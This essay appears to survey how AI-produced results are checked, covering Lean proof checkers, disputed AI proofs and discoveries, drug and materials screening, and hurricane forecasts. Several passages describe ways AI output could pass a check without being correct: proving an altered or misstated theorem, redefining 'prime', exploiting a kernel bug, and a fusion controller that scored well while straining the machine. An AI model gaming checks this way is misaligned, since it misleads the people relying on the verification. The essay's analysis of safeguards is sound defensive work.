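A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through, and in July 2026 one did. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof passed because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The Lean team issued a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

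Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a kernel. The criticism is fair, but nanoda already had a fix for its own bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected Kumar's proof.

Lean now comes with a checker, con-leche, that has itself been proved correct. If standard set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that bugs could remain in the compiler and the other software that con-leche runs on. A translation into a second programming language, con-ron, guards against those bugs, since the same one is unlikely to exist in both languages. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building con-leche with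 Claude's help. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

People must also accept the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, which roughly allow a proof to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to merge equivalent objects into one, and to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author who could add axioms freely could assume the theorem, so strict checkers reject any axioms beyond these three.

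The formal statement needs the most human judgment. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version lets a, b and c be any "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. An AI system could easily disprove it and appear to have refuted the theorem.

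Some statements are far harder to inspect. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

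A formal proof may also prove less than its readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A checker can make sure that a proof establishes the approved statement rather than an altered one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) graded AI systems with a tool called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts a submission only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. An AI system therefore can't make a theorem about primes trivial by redefining "prime". People still have to check that the trusted copy means what they intended.

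### The Jacobian counterexample: a short calculation

A polynomial map moves each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. A map that can be undone never sends two points to the same place.

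Two small examples in the plane show what the conjecture ruled out:

- The map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the determinant 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1, which is constant. The map (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it.
- The map (x, y) → (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Its determinant is 2x, which isn't constant.

A counterexample must have a constant determinant, like the first map, and send two different points to the same point, like the second. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Its polynomials, f, g and h, have degree 7. Anyone can confirm the result in two steps, where f_x means the derivative of f with respect to x.

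1. Expand f_x(g_y h_z − g_z h_y) − f_y(g_x h_z − g_z h_x) + f_z(g_x h_y − g_y h_x), and check that everything cancels except a nonzero constant.
2. Put the two colliding points into f, g and h, and check that the results agree.

Each derivative has degree at most 6, so the determinant could have degree up to 18 and up to 1,330 coefficients. All but one must be zero. Checking this by hand would be tedious, but a computer algebra program can do it easily. The same map disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because the extra coordinates can stay unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

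Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a formal check in Isabelle followed within a day. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

### The unit distance disproof: nine readers

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n such pairs. Erdős knew of somewhat better arrangements, but conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+ε) for any positive ε, however small.

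In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. A reader has to follow the proof to check the result, because it concerns infinitely many arrangements and measuring one can't confirm it. The proof builds the arrangements with algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the fractions.

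Nine mathematicians did so and wrote an explanation that others could study. They acted as overseers in the usual sense, and their understanding widened the set of answers people could accept. But expert reading is slow, and having nine people read each of OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 6,500 readings.

### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, is a complex number with real part one half. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers. If true, the hypothesis would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value.

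On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof after four checks:

- Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
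- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the exported proof. The export was inert, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) documents a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and the checker nanoda found no error in nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a run of about five hours. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary,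 but nobody had to wait for the shorter version before accepting the theorem.

Work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows another limit of machine checking. In September OpenAI proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two proofs don't correspond. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written argument. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the case with no outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu reports that they had not yet released the proof's numerical part.

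### What a novelty filter would have done

A novelty filter could compare an answer's conclusion with what experts expect, or its form with earlier mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that mathematicians had expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, that most had thought the same of the Jacobian conjecture, and that almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion relevant cases.

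| Result | Filter on conclusions | Filter on form |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Blocks it, since it contradicts expert belief | Probably passes it, since it is an ordinary-looking list of polynomials |
| Unit distance disproof | Blocks it, since it contradicts expert belief | Probably blocks it, since the method is unusual for this subject |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Passes it | Blocks it, since no earlier proof of a major theorem looked like this |

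Neither filter lets all three through. Passing a filter is also little evidence that an answer is correct, because a filter on conclusions would let through every wrong proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a filter on form would let through countless polynomial maps that aren't counterexamples.

On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres notes that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. A filter that favoured familiar-looking work would have ranked the draft above the Lean files.

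### How often unchecked claims are right

Famous successes give no idea of how many wrong proofs AI systems produce along the way. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language and reviews them itself, provides a better estimate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and 212 candidate solutions passed its own screen. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of these:

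| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems autonomously, so even some of the 13 were not new discoveries of its own.

Someone who trusted Aletheia's screen would have been right about one time in 15, close to the 5% chance in the earlier example of an unfamiliar answer. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed candidates, leaving 63. But if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, only 13 of those 63 (21%) would have answered the intended question, and the other 50 would have been valid proofs of something else.

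That problem does arise with formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. In one of the other three, "density" had several possible meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

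OpenAI's October papers are harder to use as a base rate. Liu reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI revised fourteen papers and withdrew three others, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Those 17 are 2.4% of the papers, which is a minimum because few people could have read most of them by then.

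A low success rate matters much less with a proof checker. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems and gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. At that success rate, if a judge accepted even one in 20 of the wrong proofs, most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The proof checker Lean rejects the failed attempts, so they cost money but don't mislead anyone.

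### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Checkers can also fail by rejecting correct answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems, avoids formal proofs by asking for objects that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Each problem needs its own test program. In July 2026 the benchmark dropped two problems because their programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

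Proof checkers can also reject good solutions when they run out of time or memory. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested AI systems on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A checker called SafeVerify accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. Adamczewski then ran a second checker, Comparator, on the same submissions. It accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory, and it rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had a defect, leaving 144 accepted. By Comparator's verdicts, SafeVerify had wrongly rejected two of 144 good solutions, or 1.4%.

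A proof can be too large for a computer to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Many correct arguments never reach the checker. Mathlib may lack the definitions a theorem needs. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An AI system may find a valid argument but fail to formalise the standard results that the argument relies on. No checker can accept every truth of arithmetic without also accepting falsehoods, because of the limit on sound filters.

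These false rejections are easier to correct than those of a novelty filter, which an author can get past only by making the proof less strange. Lean identifies the step that failed, so the author can repair it and submit the proof again. In Adamczewski's tests, the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

### Does a proof have to give people insight?

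Some philosophers and mathematicians object to accepting theorems in this way. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share a proof, understand it, and gain insight from it. They think proof is special because it gives a reader who follows it a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians trust one another's results in practice, but in principle any of them could check the argument alone.

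Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Mathematicians had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. No person could check all the cases. But Appel and Haken supplied the strategy and the computer only worked through it, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the AI system also supplied much of the strategy.

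One reason to accept these proofs as knowledge is that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The people who did so in November relied on software, much as someone multiplying two long numbers relies on a calculator, and didn't have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word. That software had received far more scrutiny than most referees' reports. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) adds that mathematicians have long based their claim to absolute certainty on David Hilbert's formal definition of proof, but says he knows of nobody who has submitted a paper that strictly followed it. Lean proofs come much closer to that definition.

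A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A correct proof of the hypothesis would establish those results too, even if nobody understood the proof yet.

The case for accepting a machine-checked proof is stronger if the question is whether people may rely on the theorem. Requiring people to understand the proof first would have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and would have done little to prevent errors that several independent checkers had missed. Understanding does provide some protection that a checker can't, because a person who understands a theorem is more likely to notice if its formal statement doesn't mean what was intended. This matters a lot when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, but much less for the Riemann hypothesis,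 because experts had examined its statement before the proof existed.

The critics have a stronger case on the question of what mathematicians have gained. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) welcomes the proof but tells students that understanding is the goal. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread view that proofs have always been a proxy for understanding, and that they are a less valuable proxy when a machine can produce them without it. He proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems used to earn.

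The work of explaining the Riemann proof has started. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the results of 20 November by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is already 265 pages long but still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. If Alpöge had held back the Lean files until he could explain them, nobody else could have begun this work.

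## What happens when only an experiment or time can check the answer?

Nobody can prove that a molecule will cure an infection or that a hurricane will land in Florida. People have to run an experiment or wait, and until then they have only a prediction. Chemists use a formal envelope to decide which predictions to trust.

### The applicability domain

A program that predicts toxicity learns from molecules that chemists have already tested. Its applicability domain is the set of molecules for which its makers expect reliable predictions. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library for chemists that includes eleven ways to define this domain. The paper takes the strict view that predictions are trustworthy only for molecules that resemble the training data.

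The simplest boundary is a bounding box, which records the lowest and highest value of each property in the training data. Because it checks each property separately, it can let in odd combinations. Suppose the heavy training molecules all dissolve well in fat and the light ones all dissolve poorly. A heavy molecule that dissolves poorly is inside the box, although the training data contains nothing like it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training data, would probably exclude it.

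Other methods are novelty filters, which need a measure of likeness. Chemists often describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the small patterns of atoms it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is

patterns found in both / patterns found in at least one.

If one molecule has 40 patterns, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Identical fingerprints score 1, and fingerprints with no patterns in common score 0.

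The choice of cutoff is partly a judgment call. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), which used AI to design molecules with a smell, first measured how similar each training molecule was to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The median similarity was 0.542, and about 95% of the molecules scored above 0.2465. The researchers could have used 0.2465 as the cutoff for selecting candidates, but chose the round figure of 0.35. Because the choice strongly affects which molecules fall within the limit, they also reported results for 0.2465 and 0.40. Researchers must also choose how to measure distance. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) compresses many chemical properties into a few and takes the average distance to the five nearest training molecules.

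Predictions get worse further from the training data, but they don't become useless. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the nearest training molecule. It measured how often its model ranked a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one, which guessing would do half the time. The average was 86% for the most familiar group and 77% for the least familiar. The model's stated probabilities also became less accurate. The size of the drop varied a lot between types of toxicity. The figure fell from 96% to 71% for one test involving the oestrogen receptor, but changed only modestly for the Ames test, which looks for mutations. *ToxLens* therefore warns against using similarity as a rule for judging whether any single prediction is reliable. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) likewise found fingerprint distance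 less useful for spotting unreliable predictions than for finding molecules with similar properties.

These results justify flagging unfamiliar molecules, and a flag can affect what people test. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found that its model's errors grew with distance from the training data, and automatically gave candidates outside the model's domain a lower priority for expensive follow-up. If the money runs out before researchers reach those candidates, the low priority has the same effect as a rejection.

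Ranking candidates only by their chance of success can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a familiar molecule has a 50% chance of working and would be worth 1 if it did, while an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance and would be worth 20. Excluding the cost of the test, testing the familiar molecule is worth 0.5 on average and testing the unfamiliar one is worth 2.

### Antibiotics: filtering for novelty

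Antibiotic researchers have good reason to want unfamiliar molecules, because bacteria that resist one drug often resist its close relatives. Some researchers have therefore used the novelty filter in reverse, to discard candidates that are too similar to existing antibiotics.

In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, which introduced the compound halicin, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) used experiments to check a neural network's predictions. They tested 2,335 molecules to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained the network on the results. The network then scored 6,111 compounds from a library of drugs and drug candidates on how likely they were to do the same. Of the 99 highest-scoring compounds they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-scoring ones.

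Halicin was among the 51. Researchers had previously studied it as a possible diabetes treatment, and its Tanimoto similarity to the antibiotic metronidazole is only about 0.21. It successfully treated mice infected with *Clostridioides difficile* or a highly resistant strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii*.

The team next searched more than 107 million molecules for ones with high scores and a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic. It tested 23 of these, and eight were active.

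This filter measured how much a molecule differed from known antibiotics, whereas an applicability domain concerns how much it differs from the model's training data. Most of the 2,335 training molecules were not effective against *E. coli*, so a molecule can resemble some of them and still be unlike every known antibiotic. Researchers looking for a new drug want a candidate that is close to the training data but far from the drugs doctors already use, so they need to measure the two differences separately.

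Later systems designed molecules instead of choosing them from a library. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, generated more than 36 million candidates against the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and staph infections. For gonorrhoea, they started from chemical fragments and threw out those resembling known antibiotics. Suppliers could make only two of about 80 chosen gonorrhoea candidates, and one of them worked. The team also made 22 candidates against staph, and six worked. The best compound for each disease reduced infections in mice.

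In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed the manufacturing problem by assembling designs from purchasable chemicals using known reactions. They made 79 molecules and found 13 that were potent against staph, seven of which were structurally new. One treated infected wounds in mice.

| Search | Candidates considered | Tested in the laboratory | Active | Worked in mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
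| Halicin search | 6,111 | 99 | 51 | Halicin |
| Larger search with the same method | Over 107 million | 23 | 8 | – |
| Generated molecules | Over 36 million | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Molecules built from purchasable parts | Tens of billions | 79 | 13 | 1 |

The success rates range from 16% to 52%, but they can't be ranked because the studies searched for different things and used different standards for "active". In three of the four searches, most of the predictions researchers tested were wrong. This did little harm because, once somebody has made the molecule, it takes about a day to see whether bacteria grow in a dish, and a test this quick and clear is worth running even on unlikely candidates.

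Killing bacteria in a dish does not show that a compound is a good drug, since bleach does that too. Toxicity tests, animal studies and human trials each rule out more candidates, and each takes longer than the one before. A result in mice justifies more research, but it is weak evidence that a compound will be safe and effective in patients.

### Materials: disputed discoveries

Materials science shows what can go wrong when researchers don't agree on what counts as a discovery, or when a test is hard to interpret. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 of them were stable according to an updated calculation. "New" means the structure was missing from the databases the team used, and "stable" means no combination of competing known compounds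 has a lower energy.

According to the paper, other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures. This is decent evidence that the predictions are realistic, but it isn't evidence that AI led anyone to a new material, since those researchers made the crystals without GNoME's help.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) applied a stricter standard, that compounds be novel, credible and useful. They found little evidence of any that were all three. Many predictions were small variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. They considered GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds rather than materials, because a compound becomes a material only when it has some function.

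The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, went further by making its targets. It mixed and heated powders, measured how the products scattered X-rays, and used software to identify them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They counted a target as new to the lab if it was missing from the training data for the lab's recipe-writing software. As far as they knew, nobody had made most of the targets before.

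In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined all of the lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The predicted crystals had each element in its own set of positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the resulting "disordered" compound may already be known. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable.

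Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, which made many compounds without human help, but not of the claim that the compounds were new. An experiment gives strong evidence for a prediction only if it would have come out differently had the prediction been wrong. Here it often would not have, because the software that proposed the crystals and the software that identified the products both failed to account for disorder.

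### Designs that experts thought impossible or unwise

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum-optics experiments. As he told Dharna and colleagues, the program combined lasers, crystals and other laboratory equipment at random, calculated the resulting state of the light, and reported the arrangement if the particles of light were entangled in the right way. Entangled particles have linked properties. For example, two particles might always have the same colour, and with three possible colours, the entanglement has three dimensions. The program added useful arrangements to its toolbox to build on later.

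Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of particles entangled in three dimensions. He assumed that the upper limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later he found that the program had reached 10.

A range check that discarded anything above nine dimensions would have deleted this result as an error. Krenn spent a few days discussing it with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of particles, but in the program's design, either the first crystal or the second produced all of them, with both possibilities in superposition. This made the source of the particles another property that could be entangled.

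Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated the technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know this, and nobody had connected it with complex entanglement. Once the team understood the design, they could extend the idea by hand. They counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They found the same sequence in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. They now use graphs to design experiments, and several groups have observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

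Krenn could resolve his doubt quickly because the simulator used established physics and each design was small enough to study. His limit on what the equipment could do was a guess. When a strange answer contradicts a guess rather than a measurement, it makes sense to check the guess first.

Experts can also be right to refuse a design that works. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the hot plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished physicists who had spent years perfecting their own controllers. But it relied partly on coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared something would eventually break. The team then removed those coils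 from the network's control and successfully retrained it.

The two-second test measured stability accurately but did not measure wear. The physicists objected because they knew something that the score left out. Their objection differed from Krenn's assumption because they could name the harm and explain how it would happen. Accepting it also meant giving up little, since another controller did the job without the strain.

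### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is next to a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing.

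Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the usual software for searching genetic databases sorts results by features that researchers choose in advance, so it misses other kinds of anomalies. Human experts can notice these anomalies, but there is far too much data for them to read.

The agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, with no human input. The agents found about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review. The CRISPR-like system came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an odd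 enzyme reported a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". Before filing its report, the agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, and looked for earlier papers about them.

The announcement contained several claims, and the evidence for them differed:

- The repeats exist. Anyone can confirm this by reading the DNA sequences, which show 3 to 21 copies and none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR.
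- The repeats are active. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that they produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In earlier published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.
- The enzyme works, and works on those RNAs. Nobody had shown this yet.
- The system does something useful. Nobody knew what it did at all.

The resemblance to CRISPR was a reason to run more experiments, since only a handful of known systems share these features and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. But it was not evidence that this system could edit genes. According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, thought the repeats deserved further study, and Anthropic hopes such searches could turn weeks or months of expert analysis into hours. Faster searching won't speed up the laboratory work, so if agents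 produce leads a hundred times faster, most of the leads will have to wait to be tested.

The finding may also have been less new than it seemed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had worked on the same enzyme system for four years and suspected that Claude had drawn on his work. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) had described the discovery as autonomous, with only "high-level direction" from its scientists.

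The dispute matters for assigning credit and for judging how well agents search alone, but it has little bearing on whether the system is real. If the two teams worked independently, their agreement makes the finding more credible. If they didn't, others can still check the DNA sequences and the RNA measurements.

### Hurricanes and trust by track record

Forecasters can't run an experiment on a hurricane before it arrives, and coastal towns can't wait to see which forecast was right, but they can learn how often a source has been right before.

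Google DeepMind's hurricane model has quickly built up such a record. The US National Hurricane Center began using it in its official forecasts in 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September 2026 the model had predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. It also beat the center's own path forecasts in both oceans. The comparison used data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, rather than from Google.

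The model learns patterns from past weather, whereas conventional models calculate the motion of the air from physical equations. For either kind, the error is the distance between the predicted position and the real one, which people can measure without understanding the model's internal calculations.

In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Isaias, the season's first Atlantic hurricane, would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east on 7 October but kept it west of DeepMind's (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). Two days later, Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, with winds of 105 miles per hour.

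Forecasters were able to move partway because a storm track is a quantity, and quantities can be averaged. (There is no useful average of "this proof is valid" and "this proof is invalid".) Suppose one forecast typically misses by 60 miles and another by 80, with independent errors that average out to zero. The best combination gives the first forecast a weight of

80² / (60² + 80²) = 0.64,

and typically misses by only 48 miles, which is better than either forecast alone. The benefit depends on the forecasts making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the less accurate forecast adds nothing. A model that people don't understand can therefore improve a forecast without anyone having to trust it completely. In the case of Isaias the caution probably cost some accuracy, but a single storm can't show that forecasters should have abandoned it.

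### Does the record cover unusual storms?

A record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm gets about 40, but a model that mispredicts the surrounding winds may get all 40 wrong for the same reason. Storms are closer to independent tests. If one model was more accurate than another on 15 storms out of 20, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if the two were equally good, that model would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But if only three of those storms were of some unusual type, it could be more accurate on all three by luck one time in eight.

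AI weather models can fail on storms stronger than any in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes from the training data of the FourCastNet model. The retrained model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms and underestimated their strength, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

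This result is a serious warning about storm strength, but it doesn't settle how DeepMind's model would behave, because FourCastNet is a different and older system. A good record on storm paths could also extend further than a good record on strength, because a storm's path depends largely on the winds around it, which may be ordinary even if the storm is not. The ocean-basin result suggests that "unlike the data" should mean unlike anything in the data in the ways that affect the outcome. Forecasting a Category 5 storm in a new place requires less extrapolation than forecasting the first Category 5 storm anywhere.

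Conventional models are useful here because their equations still apply to an unprecedented storm, even though the computer only approximates them. A large disagreement between a conventional model and an AI model is therefore a good reason for forecasters to look harder, but it doesn't show which model is right. The AI model was right when the two disagreed during Isaias, but there would be more reason to trust the physical equations in a storm stronger than any on record.

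One model's good record also doesn't show that another model is reliable. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, stresses that other AI hurricane models don't automatically share the quality of DeepMind's. The same caution applies to new versions of a model, and by September 2026 Google was already showing forecasts from a newer experimental version, WeatherNext 3. Developers can rerun a new version on old storms, but it may have learned from those storms or from later decisions about what worked on them, so forecasts issued before the outcome are better evidence.

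### How the cases compare

| Claim | Cost of a test | Delay | Harm from acting on a wrong answer | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A molecule stops bacteria in a dish | Making the molecule | About a day after that | Little | 48% to 84% of those tested |
| A crystal is a new material | Robot time and expert analysis | Days, then months of dispute | Wasted research | 17 of 58 by the A-Lab's count, all 58 by its critics' |
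| A quantum-optics design works | A calculation, then equipment | Days to calculate, longer to build | Little | Unknown |
| A controller is good for a reactor | Time on a rare machine | Seconds for stability, far longer for wear | A broken reactor | Unknown |
| An enzyme system has a use | Many laboratory experiments | Unknown | Little, until people use it | Unknown for the other 18 reports |
| A hurricane will follow a given path | Almost nothing, since the storm comes anyway | Up to five days | Deaths, or needless evacuations | Every forecast has some error |

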